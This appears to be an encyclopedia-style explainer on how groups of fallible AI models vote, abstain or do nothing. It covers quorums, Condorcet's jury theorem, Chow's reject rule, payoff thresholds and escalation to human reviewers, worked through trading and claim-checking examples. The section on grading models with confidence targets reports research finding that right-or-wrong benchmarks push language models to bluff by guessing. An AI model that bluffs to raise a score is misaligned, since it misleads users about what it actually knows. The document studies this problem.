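# Voting by fallible AI models that can abstain or do nothing

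## What does it mean for a group of AI models to vote, abstain or do nothing?

Voting among AI models combines several fallible answers into one decision. An operator puts the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and a rule fixed in advance turns the answers into an action or no action. Panels of language models already check facts, review code and grade other models' work, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). Voting suits questions that have a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and its users hope the group will find that answer more often than a single model would.

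Suppose an investment firm asks five models whether a proposed trade will make money. Three answer yes, one answers no, and one answers "don't know". Whether the firm makes the trade depends on its voting rule. If it follows the majority of votes cast, yes wins by three to one and the firm makes the trade. If it requires four yes votes, it does not trade.

Each of the five models is a voter, and one model run five times would also make five voters. A voter abstains when it answers "don't know" instead of voting for either side. The group does nothing when its rule does not allow it to act. The default outcome is what happens then. Here, the firm keeps its cash and misses the profit if the trade would have made money. The quorum is the number of votes the rule requires for an action, and the margin is the number of votes by which the leading answer beats its rival, which is two in this case.

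### Abstaining and doing nothing are separate choices

A voter's abstention and the group's decision to do nothing are both ways of holding back under uncertainty, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a firm asks five models whether to place a trade and requires a quorum of four yes votes. If four models vote yes and the fifth abstains, the firm places the trade. If the models split three to two, the firm does nothing, even though none of them abstained.

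*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) describes a scheme in which each voter decides whether to abstain. Voters first go through practice rounds with feedback, which they use to estimate their own reliability. Each then votes in the final round only if it is confident enough that it does better than a coin toss. A vote counts as +1 or −1 and an abstention as 0, and the majority of the votes cast decides. The group has no separate threshold to meet, so it reaches a decision unless there is a tie, however few voters remain.

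In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025), every model must answer, but the group returns "no consensus" unless enough of them give the same answer. The paper tests this on 500 heart-surgery reports, from which copies of a small language model had to extract facts such as how badly a heart valve leaked. On that question, requiring more copies to agree raised the share of correct answers among those the group still gave from 70% to 93%. The individual copies had not improved, but the group had stopped answering where they disagreed.

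The voting rule also determines what an abstention does. Under a quorum of four yes votes out of five, "don't know" has the same effect as "no" because neither adds to the count. Under a majority of votes cast, an abstention leaves the decision to the other voters, while a "no" can defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass.

### Counting the outcomes

To judge a rule, the firm needs to know what happened when it acted and what would have happened if it had acted when it didn't. In trading, it can usually work out the latter from later prices. Here is an invented record of 100 proposed trades.

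| | Trade pays | Trade loses |
|---|---|---|
| Group acts | 40 | 10 (false positives) |
| Group does nothing | 20 (missed opportunities) | 30 |

A false positive occurs when the group acts and the action is wrong. A missed opportunity occurs when the group does nothing but acting would have been right. The action rate is the share of all cases in which the group acts, and the selective risk is the error rate among only those cases. If a group considers 100 trades, acts on 50 and is wrong on 10 of those, its action rate is 50% and its selective risk is 20%. Dividing the 10 errors by all 100 trades gives 10%, which looks better but measures how often the group acts wrongly across all cases, including those where it does nothing. It is therefore useful to check which denominator a published error rate uses.

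These measures come from machine learning, where a classifier that may decline to answer is an old idea. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair of functions. One function, f, gives an answer for each case x, and the other, g, equals 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it outputs "don't know". Their term for the action rate is coverage. With a loss ℓ that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E for the average over cases, the definitions are

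$$\text{action rate} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]},$$

where y is the right answer. Nothing in the formulas requires f to be a single model. It can equally be the leading answer of a group, with g standing for the group's rule.

A low selective risk means little without the action rate. A firm that places one safe trade in 100 and wins has a selective risk of zero, but on the record above it would have missed 59 profitable trades. For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage, with each adjusted to answer the same share of questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) instead classifies each withheld answer by what the model would otherwise have said. It counts withholding a wrong answer as a correct abstention and withholding a right one as "lost value", which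 is the same as a missed opportunity. How many missed opportunities a firm should accept to avoid one false positive depends on how much each costs.

What counts as acting depends on the application. A group that answers medical questions acts whenever it releases an answer, whatever the answer is. A firm that can only buy or not buy acts when the vote is yes. It does nothing if the majority votes no or the vote is inconclusive.

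### Condorcet's jury theorem

The main theoretical reason to let fallible voters decide together is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It makes four assumptions. The question has two possible answers, one of them right. Every voter has the same competence p, meaning the probability that its answer is right, and p is greater than one half. The voters' errors are independent, so that knowing one voter to be wrong tells you nothing about the rest. And everyone votes. The number of correct votes then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and for an odd number n of voters the majority is right with probability

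$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly k correct votes, and the sum covers every k that is a majority. According to the theorem, P rises and approaches 1 as n increases through the odd numbers.

If five independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.837. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three (0.309), exactly four (0.360) or all five (0.168) are right. With eleven such voters, the probability rises to 0.922. If each voter is right with probability only 0.4, the majority of a larger group is less likely to be right.

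| Voters | Majority right, competence 0.7 | Majority right, competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 |

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that shows why one half is the dividing line. Add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote. If the majority was wrong by one vote, two correct newcomers rescue it; if it was right by one vote, two wrong newcomers spoil it. Writing n as 2m + 1, the difference between the two probabilities comes to

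$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right except the last is always positive, and the last changes sign at p = 1/2. By the same formula, the benefit of adding voters shrinks as the group grows. At competence 0.7, going from one voter to three adds 0.084, and going from three to five adds 0.053.

Suppose the firm uses a simple majority of five voters, each with competence 0.7, to decide on 1,000 trades, half of which would be profitable. If the voters are equally good at spotting profitable and unprofitable trades, the firm makes about 418 good trades and 82 bad ones, and misses another 82 that would have been profitable. Its action rate is 50% and its selective risk is 16.3%, compared with 30% for a single voter. The firm can lower this risk by requiring more than a simple majority, but it will then miss more profitable trades.

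The same assumptions help interpret the three-to-one vote at the start. Five such voters are unanimous only 17% of the time, so some disagreement is normal even when a panel is working well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that even with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions. The strength of the evidence depends on the margin. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a two-vote lead at competence 0.7 makes the leading answer right with probability 0.845, whether the vote is eight to six or three to one. Applying that figure to the firm's vote assumes that the abstention is uninformative, which may be wrong, since a model might abstain more often on questions that are hard for all of them.

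The theorem also no longer applies when a voter abstains. Four voters can tie, and at competence 0.7 they do so 26% of the time. The firm then needs a rule for ties and will probably do nothing.

### Where the voters come from

The easiest way to get five voters is to run one model five times with some randomness in its output, which engineers call self-consistency. Sasahara and colleagues point out that this satisfies the independence assumption exactly for any single question, because each run with the same prompt and settings is a fresh draw from the same distribution. But competence can vary between questions. A model that is right on 70% of questions overall may be right in almost every run on some of them and in fewer than half its runs on others.

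Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always answers one half of the questions correctly and has competence 0.4 on each question in the other half. Its average competence is 0.7. A majority vote over five runs is correct with probability 1.0 on the first half and 0.317 on the second, an average of 0.659, which is worse than asking once. With eleven runs, the average falls to 0.623. For the theorem's conclusion to hold for repeated runs, competence therefore has to exceed one half on the question being asked, not just on average.

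Voting can make real models less likely to answer a question correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the probability of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The average probability still rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 and from 0.273 to 0.313, because a few questions gained a great deal. The questions had four options, so a right answer given in 40% of runs could win if the wrong answers were split. The point below which voting hurts is therefore not exactly one half, as it is with two options, but the mechanism is the same. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in two open models.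 Reasoning cut the share of questions with fewer than half the runs correct from 37% to 14%, but the remaining wrong answers agreed with one another more often, so voting was less likely to correct them.

Repeated runs of a model can also fail to produce a useful vote. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a test on legal documents in which, for each of 30 items, Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer all twelve times it received the same request. A majority vote over such runs returns the same answer as a single run and costs several times as much.

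One remedy is to use the same model for every vote but give it different examples and context each time. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers built this way for speakers at city council meetings. Separately they were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote had an accuracy of 87.7%. If their errors had been independent, that accuracy would have been about 94%, so voting helped much less than the theorem predicts.

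The more expensive remedy is to use different models, from different developers if possible. This makes competence above one half on every question somewhat more plausible, since one model may know what another does not, but it makes independence harder to assume. Models that never see each other's answers can still share training data, or read the same misleading news report before the trade. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that their votes carried as much information as about two independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%.

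Models also differ in competence, which the simple form of the theorem does not allow for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* identifies this as the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. If one voter has competence 0.9 and two others have 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.792, even when their errors are fully independent. The firm would do better to ask only the best model, provided it knows which one that is.

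## When is doing nothing better than acting?

Doing nothing is better than acting when acting would, on average, leave the group worse off. The larger the loss from a wrong action relative to the gain from a right one, the surer the group has to be before acting. A firm that loses three times as much on a bad trade as it earns on a good one needs stronger evidence before trading than a firm whose gains and losses are equal.

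### The payoff threshold

Let p be the probability that an action is right, given the votes and whatever else the group knows. Suppose that a right action gains G, a wrong one loses L and doing nothing costs m. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and doing nothing is worth −m. Acting is better when

$$pG-(1-p)L>-m, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{L-m}{G+L}.$$

If a good trade earns 1, a bad one loses 3 (both after transaction costs) and staying out costs nothing, the threshold is 3/4. At that probability, three good trades offset one bad one. If the firm also owes its client a penalty of 1 whenever it leaves the money uninvested, the threshold falls to (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, and the firm should make some trades it would otherwise have turned down.

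If the penalty rises to 3, the threshold falls to zero. Even a trade that is certain to fail then loses no more than staying out, so the firm may as well always trade, and the vote no longer matters. The same is true whenever m is at least L. The penalty can also be negative, because staying out can earn money. If idle cash earns interest of 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.8.

The profit a firm misses by staying out does not belong in m, because the formula already counts that profit as a gain from acting. A firm that counted it again, as a cost of 1, would set its threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.75. It would then accept trades with a 60% chance of success, which lose 0.6 on average.

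The earlier invented record of 100 trades shows how much the cost of doing nothing matters. The group acted on 50 trades, 40 of which made money, and declined 50, 20 of which would have made money. The totals below use G = 1 and L = 3.

| Cost of doing nothing | Follow the group's rule | Make every trade | Make no trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −60 | 0 |
| 1 | −40 | −60 | −100 |
| 2 | −90 | −60 | −200 |

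When doing nothing costs 2, the threshold is 25%. The trades that the group declined had a 40% success rate, so it should have made them too. The voters give the same answers in every row, but a rule that makes money in the first row does worse than making every trade in the last.

Calculating the probability p from a vote count requires knowing how competent the voters are, because p is not the share of yes votes. Under ideal assumptions, the three-to-one vote described earlier gave a probability of 0.845, which is enough for a threshold of 0.75 but not for one of 0.9. The formula compares averages, which suits a firm that makes many small trades. If one bad trade could bankrupt the firm, L has to include the cost of bankruptcy.

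### Chow's reject rule

Engineers reached the same result while designing machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as statistical inference, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct answers. In the form that later papers use, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for declining to answer. The machine should give its most probable answer only if that answer's probability is at least 1 − c. This is the payoff threshold with G = 0, L = 1 and m = c. Any other set of payoffs can be converted to this scale by setting c = (G + m)/(G + L), so the firm's two thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 correspond to c = 0.25 and c = 0.5.

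With two possible answers and c = 0.2, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability is unnecessary, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is more than 0.5, the machine never declines, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least one half. The cost of declining can also differ from case to case, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x). A firm could use this to set a different threshold for each trade.

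In 1970 Chow showed how errors and rejections trade off against each other. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the trade-off equals the rejection threshold c. At c = 0.2, declining another 100 cases avoids about 20 wrong answers and gives up about 80 right ones. At c = 0.05, it avoids only about 5 wrong answers. So as the machine declines more cases, it gives up more right answers for each error it avoids.

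The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), they can't be known exactly in practice. Suppose a group estimates an 80% chance of success for trades that succeed 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.75, it makes those trades and loses an average of 0.2 on each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. A firm with a record of past votes and results can similarly choose the thresholds that would have made the most money, but it then needs new cases to check that they still work.

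### Grading models with confidence targets

The threshold also helps explain why language models guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "don't know". The threshold is therefore zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers.

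Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. They argue that developers who optimise their models for such tests teach them to bluff. Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer is right with probability p should then answer only if

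$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>t.$$

Targets of 0.5, 0.75, and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3, and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 0.75 target, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guesser's score drops to 28 and the other model's stays at 60.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers. The new part is telling the model the penalty in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does well when it is high and a bold model does well when it is low. If the instructions state the penalty, the same model can do well in both cases by changing how often it answers.

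Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether the way answers are graded affects which methods look worthwhile. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models from late 2025. In one condition, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. This amounts to a two-voter panel that answers only if both voters agree.

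For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut right answers from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that it cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. Accuracy alone reflects only the 10-point loss, but the check also removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. All four models lost accuracy when they used the check, but all four gained when the instructions stated a penalty of 1.

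Telling the models the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the graders applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it, and 0.18 when the instructions mentioned it. But the models still answered too often. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

The main objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that responds well to a stated penalty may still be poor at judging how serious a mistake would be. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating how much weight an elevator can carry could be dangerous. A test that sets the same penalty for both errors doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish them. The objection matters less to a firm that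 runs its own panel, since it can estimate G, L and m and write the resulting threshold into the prompt.

### Unequal costs and unequal evidence

Some mistakes are worse than others even on a single question. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, study systems that check scientific claims. They assume that supporting a false claim, such as that a useless treatment works, costs more than rejecting a true one. Call these costs F and R. If the system has to choose between the two verdicts, it should support the claim only when

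$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}>\frac{F}{R}.$$

If wrongly supporting a claim is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the system should support the claim only when the odds in its favour are more than three to one, which means a probability above 0.75. It should reject the claim at any lower probability, even at 0.7, when the claim is probably true.

A system that can support a claim, reject it or abstain has two thresholds. Suppose the penalty is 6 for supporting a false claim, 2 for rejecting a true one and 1 for abstaining. If a claim is true with probability p, supporting it has an expected penalty of 6(1 − p), which is less than 1 only if p is above 0.83. Rejecting it has an expected penalty of 2p, which is less than 1 only if p is below 0.5. The system therefore needs to be 83% sure that a claim is true before supporting it, but only 50% sure that it is false before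 rejecting it.

Abdaljalil and colleagues build this imbalance into their system in a simpler way. A language model first splits the claim into conditions that must hold, such as that a study covered the right patients and measured the right outcome. A second model then checks each essential condition against the evidence and marks it as supported, contradicted or missing. The system supports the claim only if the evidence supports every essential condition, and rejects it if the evidence contradicts even one. Otherwise, it reports that there is not enough information. It can also withhold any of these verdicts if its confidence score is too low.

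Requiring every condition to pass can block true claims. If the second model correctly marks a supported condition as supported 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a true claim with three conditions passes only 73% of the time. If the model also marks a supported condition as contradicted 5% of the time, the system rejects 14% of these true claims outright. The requirement also stays the same whether false support is twice or twenty times as harmful as false rejection, although the correct probability threshold for accepting a claim would rise from 0.67 to 0.95.

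The experiments give only weak support for the scheme. The paper reports results for six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. For all six, when the system withheld the least confident fifth of answers, the remaining answers had a higher error rate than the full set. With Flan-T5, the rate rose from 44% to 46%, so only about 35% of the withheld answers were wrong. A confidence threshold reduces the error rate only if the answers it withholds are wrong more often than the rest, which was not the case here.

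The error rate did fall on SciFact, the other test set, from about 60% to 51% at the same action rate. But a version of the system that ignored the evidence and gave a default answer scored 100% there. This suggests that every claim in the test had the same right answer. If so, the results are weak evidence of how well the system can tell true claims from false ones.

### When doing nothing does harm

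The claim-checking paper's model has no penalty for abstaining and no reward for a right verdict. With G = 0 and m = 0, the payoff threshold is 1, so the system would answer only when it is certain. The paper avoids this by choosing the confidence cutoff separately. Confidence targets avoid it by rewarding right answers, but they also have no penalty for "don't know".

Even a small penalty for unanswered questions can reverse the benefit of abstaining. With an unstated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a consistency check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 9 points per 100 questions but withheld about 29 more answers. If each unanswered question harms the user by more than about 0.3 points, the check leaves the user worse off overall.

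Often doing nothing is harmful only if action was needed. Let m₁ be its cost when acting would have been right and m₀ its cost when acting would have been wrong. As long as L is greater than m₀ and G + m₁ is positive, the threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{L-m_0}{(L-m_0)+(G+m_1)}.$$

Suppose the firm already owns shares and asks its panel whether to sell them before a possible crash. Selling costs 1 in fees whether or not the crash comes, so G = −1 and L = 1. Holding costs 4 if the crash comes and nothing otherwise. The threshold is 0.25, so the firm should sell if the probability of a crash is above 25%, even though a crash may be unlikely. Requiring four votes out of five might sensibly keep the firm out of bad purchases, but in this case it could keep the firm in a falling market. It would be safer to reverse the default and sell unless enough voters say that holding is safe. The same applies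 in medicine when a patient may have a dangerous infection, because the infection can spread while the panel withholds its recommendation.

### Escalating to a human

A group that is unsure can escalate the case, or pass the decision to a human. Escalating helps most near the threshold. Take G = 1, L = 3 and m = 0 again, and suppose a reviewer judges both good and bad trades correctly 90% of the time, whatever the voters said. Escalating is then worth 0.9p − 0.3(1 − p), before paying the reviewer.

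| Probability that the trade is good | Act | Do nothing | Escalate | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2.20 | 0 | −0.06 | none |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose a panel escalates 300 of the 1,000 trades it considers each day, and two reviewers each work seven hours a day and need ten minutes per trade. They can review 84 trades a day, so the backlog grows by 216 a day and reaches 1,080 after five days. Many of those trades will no longer be available. If the reviewers try to keep up instead, they have less than three minutes for each trade. If that lowers their accuracy to 70%, a review at the threshold is worth 0.30 instead of 0.60.

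The firm therefore has to decide how many cases it can escalate and choose those closest to the threshold, weighted by the amount at stake. For the rest, it must either act or do nothing. The method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* could help, since it works from limits on the rejection rate and does not require the firm to know how much harm each error does.

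### Declining once or waiting

The payoff threshold applies to a decision that the group makes only once, such as whether to accept an offer that expires today, where declining is final. If the group can decide again tomorrow, waiting is a third option and may be the best one even when p is above the threshold.

Suppose a firm is considering a trade with an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 3. Trading now is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If the firm will know tomorrow whether the trade is good, and a good trade will still earn 0.6, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The firm should wait, even though 0.8 is above the break-even probability of 0.75. If the gain will shrink to less than 0.25 overnight, the firm should trade now.

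This calculation assumes that the firm cannot undo the trade. If it could sell tomorrow at a loss of only 0.5 once it learned the trade was bad, trading now would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is better than waiting. Groups should therefore demand more evidence, and be more willing to wait for it, before taking actions they cannot reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Waiting helps only if the group learns something in the meantime. Asking the same voters again without new information gives a bad trade another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a firm makes a trade if at least four of its five voters approve, and each voter independently has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a bad trade. A bad trade then has a 3% chance of passing in a single vote. If the firm holds a fresh vote every day for ten days and trades as soon as one passes, the chance that it makes the bad trade rises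 to 27%.

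## How many votes should it take before the group acts?

The group should act when, given the votes, the probability that acting is right is above the payoff threshold. How many votes that takes depends on the voters' competence and on how common good opportunities are. The calculations below assume that every voter votes and that errors are independent. Real language models sometimes abstain and often make the same mistakes, and both change the numbers.

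### What a lead is worth

Let each voter be right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, whichever answer is correct. Suppose a votes come in for yes and b for no, out of n in total. The probability of that result is

$$\binom{n}{a}p^a q^b \ \text{ if yes is right, and } \ \binom{n}{a}q^a p^b \ \text{ if no is right.}$$

Dividing one by the other leaves (p/q) raised to the power a − b. If yes and no were equally likely before the vote, this ratio gives the odds that yes is right. With a margin of d = a − b, the probability that the leading answer is right is therefore

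$$P(\text{right}\mid d)=\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}.$$

The probability that the majority is right depends on the size of its lead, not on the number of voters, because each no vote cancels one yes vote. At competence 0.7, a majority that leads by six votes is right with probability 0.994, whether the result is 6–0 or 53–47.

This holds only if the voters' competence is already known. A hundred voters with competence 0.7 would split as closely as 53–47 on fewer than one in a thousand questions, so such a result is reason to doubt the 0.7. If their true competence on that question is 0.53, the option with the six-vote lead is right with probability only 0.67.

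### Majority, four votes or unanimity

For example, a firm might ask five models, each with competence 0.7, whether a share will rise or fall. Rises and falls are equally common. The firm can buy the share or bet on a fall, and one of these two bets will be right. A right bet earns 1, and doing nothing earns 0.

| Vote | Share of cases | Leading answer right | Average result if a wrong bet loses 3 | Average result if a wrong bet loses 15 |
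|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 | −3.80 |
| 4–1 | 39% | 0.927 | +0.71 | −0.17 |
| 5–0 | 17% | 0.986 | +0.94 | +0.77 |

With a loss of 3, the payoff threshold is 0.75. The probability that the majority is right is well above this after a 4–1 vote but below it after a 3–2 vote, so the firm should bet when at least four models agree. With a loss of 15, the threshold rises to 0.9375. A 4–1 majority is right with probability 0.927, which is just below the threshold, so the firm should bet only when the vote is unanimous.

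Averaged over all cases, including those in which the firm does nothing, the three rules earn the following amounts.

| Votes required | Action rate | Loss of 1 | Loss of 3 | Loss of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three (majority) | 100% | 0.674 | 0.348 | −1.609 |
| Four | 56% | 0.497 | 0.436 | 0.067 |
| Five (unanimity) | 17% | 0.166 | 0.161 | 0.132 |

Raising the quorum from three to four removes the bets made on 3–2 votes, and raising it to five also removes those made on 4–1 votes. A stricter rule increases earnings only if the bets it removes lose money on average. When a wrong bet loses 3, unanimity has the lowest error rate of the three rules but earns the least, because it gives up the 4–1 bets, which make an average of 0.71 each.

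The required margin follows directly from the payoffs. If doing nothing costs nothing, acting is worthwhile when

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^d>\frac{L}{G}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad d>\frac{\ln(L/G)}{\ln(p/q)}.$$

In a panel of five voters with competence 0.7, a one-vote lead is enough to act on if a wrong bet loses less than 2.3 times what a right one gains. A three-vote lead is enough up to 12.7 times, and a five-vote lead up to 69 times. Beyond that, the panel should never act. Better voters need a smaller lead. At competence 0.8, a simple majority is enough when a wrong bet loses three times what a right one gains.

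Setting the quorum by the severity of each kind of error also helps with real models, whose errors are not independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reports experiments in which 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to misleading questions. Half of the items were used to choose a quorum for each panel, and the other half to test it. On the paper's scale, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. A quorum that accounted for the severity of the two kinds of error, but treated the models' errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for shared errors as well reduced it to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from accounting for severity.

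### Adding voters without changing the margin

Voting rules written as percentages, such as "80% must agree", are common in organisations but scale up poorly. On a panel of five, 80% is four votes, a margin of three. If the firm expands its panel to eleven models and keeps the percentage, it needs nine votes, a margin of seven. It then acts on only 31% of cases and earns 0.311 per case when a wrong bet loses 3.

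If it keeps the margin of three instead, seven votes out of eleven are enough. The firm acts on 81% of cases, is wrong in 2.7% of those, and earns 0.725 per case. A larger panel reaches a given lead more often, and this is where the benefit of the extra voters comes from. (These figures leave out the cost of running the models.)

### Evaluators who approve too easily

The margin formula treats a yes and a no as equally informative, but many voters are better at recognising good proposals than bad ones, or the reverse. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out what this means for organisations in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. Their evaluators approve good projects with one probability and bad projects with a lower one, and each passes on only a verdict, without the reasons for it.

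Suppose a firm has three evaluators who each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The firm can accept a project when at least one evaluator approves it, when at least two do, or when all three do.

| Approvals required | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.657 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.216 |
| All three | 0.512 | 0.027 |

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) call an organisation a polyarchy if one approval is enough to accept a project, and a hierarchy if every level must approve. A market is roughly a polyarchy, since an inventor rejected by one company can try another. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy always accepts more bad projects than a hierarchy, and a hierarchy always rejects more good ones, as long as the evaluators are neither perfect nor completely wrong.

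The best rule again depends on the payoffs. An approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. A rejection divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Rejections are stronger evidence because these evaluators seldom reject a good project. If half of all projects are good, one approval out of three justifies acting only when a bad project loses less than about a fifth of what a good one gains. Two approvals justify it when the loss is less than about twice the gain, and three when it is less than about 19 times the gain.

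With only two evaluators, the firm has to decide what to do when they disagree. In this example, a project that only one evaluator approves has a 43% chance of being good. If the gain from a good project equals the loss from a bad one, the firm should require both approvals. If the evaluators were stricter, and approved 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, a project with one approval would have a 73% chance of being good, and one approval would be enough.

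### When good opportunities are rare

So far, half of the projects have been good. If only one in twenty is good, even unanimous approval is right only about half the time. Of 1,000 such projects, 50 are good and 950 are bad. If all three evaluators must approve, the firm accepts about 26 of the good projects and about 26 of the bad ones, because a small error rate applies to 950 bad projects. If two approvals are enough, it accepts 45 good projects and 205 bad ones.

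The margin formula can include this by multiplying the odds from the vote by the odds beforehand. Let π be the share of opportunities that are good. For voters who are equally accurate on good and bad ones, the odds after a margin of d in favour are

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^d.$$

With five voters at competence 0.7 and one good trade in twenty, a trade that gets a 5–0 vote in favour is good with probability 0.78, compared with 0.986 when half of the trades are good. After a 4–1 vote, the probability is 0.40. A firm that loses 3 on a bad trade should then act only on unanimous votes, although four votes were enough when half were good.

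Rare opportunities also make average accuracy misleading. In this example, a model that answers no to every proposal is right 95% of the time, but its vote is worthless. The firm needs to measure separately how often each model approves good trades and how often it approves bad ones.

Adding evaluators can let the group accept more good projects and fewer bad ones, which a stricter quorum alone can't do. Nine evaluators with a quorum of seven accept about 37 of the 50 good projects and 4 of the 950 bad ones. This is much better on both counts than three evaluators who must all agree, but it takes three times as many evaluations.

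### How large should the panel be?

If evaluations cost nothing, a large enough panel could screen almost perfectly. Their cost prevents this, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, examine how it affects the best panel size and the best quorum. Their model combines the quality of the projects in a single number,

$$\beta=\frac{(1-\pi)L}{\pi G},$$

which is the average loss from bad projects divided by the average gain from good ones, before any screening. When β is 1, accepting everything breaks even. If in addition the evaluators are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, a simple majority is best. A higher β calls for a larger quorum.

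As the panel grows, the quorum should grow too, but by less. If the two kinds of error are equally likely, it should grow by one vote for every two members added. This keeps the margin constant, as in the formula above, so the best quorum gets closer to half of the panel as the panel grows. The best quorum also moves toward a majority as the evaluators improve. When each additional evaluator costs more, the firm should shrink both the panel and the quorum, but the panel by more.

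Having evaluators judge a project one at a time can also lower the cost. In a committee, every member evaluates every project, while a hierarchy stops at the first rejection. With the three evaluators above and one good project in twenty, a hierarchy needs an average of only 1.44 evaluations per project instead of three, and it accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee. A firm could do this by asking its models one after another. The disadvantage is delay. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value, for instance when competitors are racing for a patent. A trade may also no longer be available by the time the last model has answered.

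### When failing to act is the danger

Industrial plants have long used voting to decide when to shut down. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes an example in which a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve closes if the pressure is too high. By default, the plant keeps running. Failing to close the valve can cause an explosion, while closing it needlessly only stops production.

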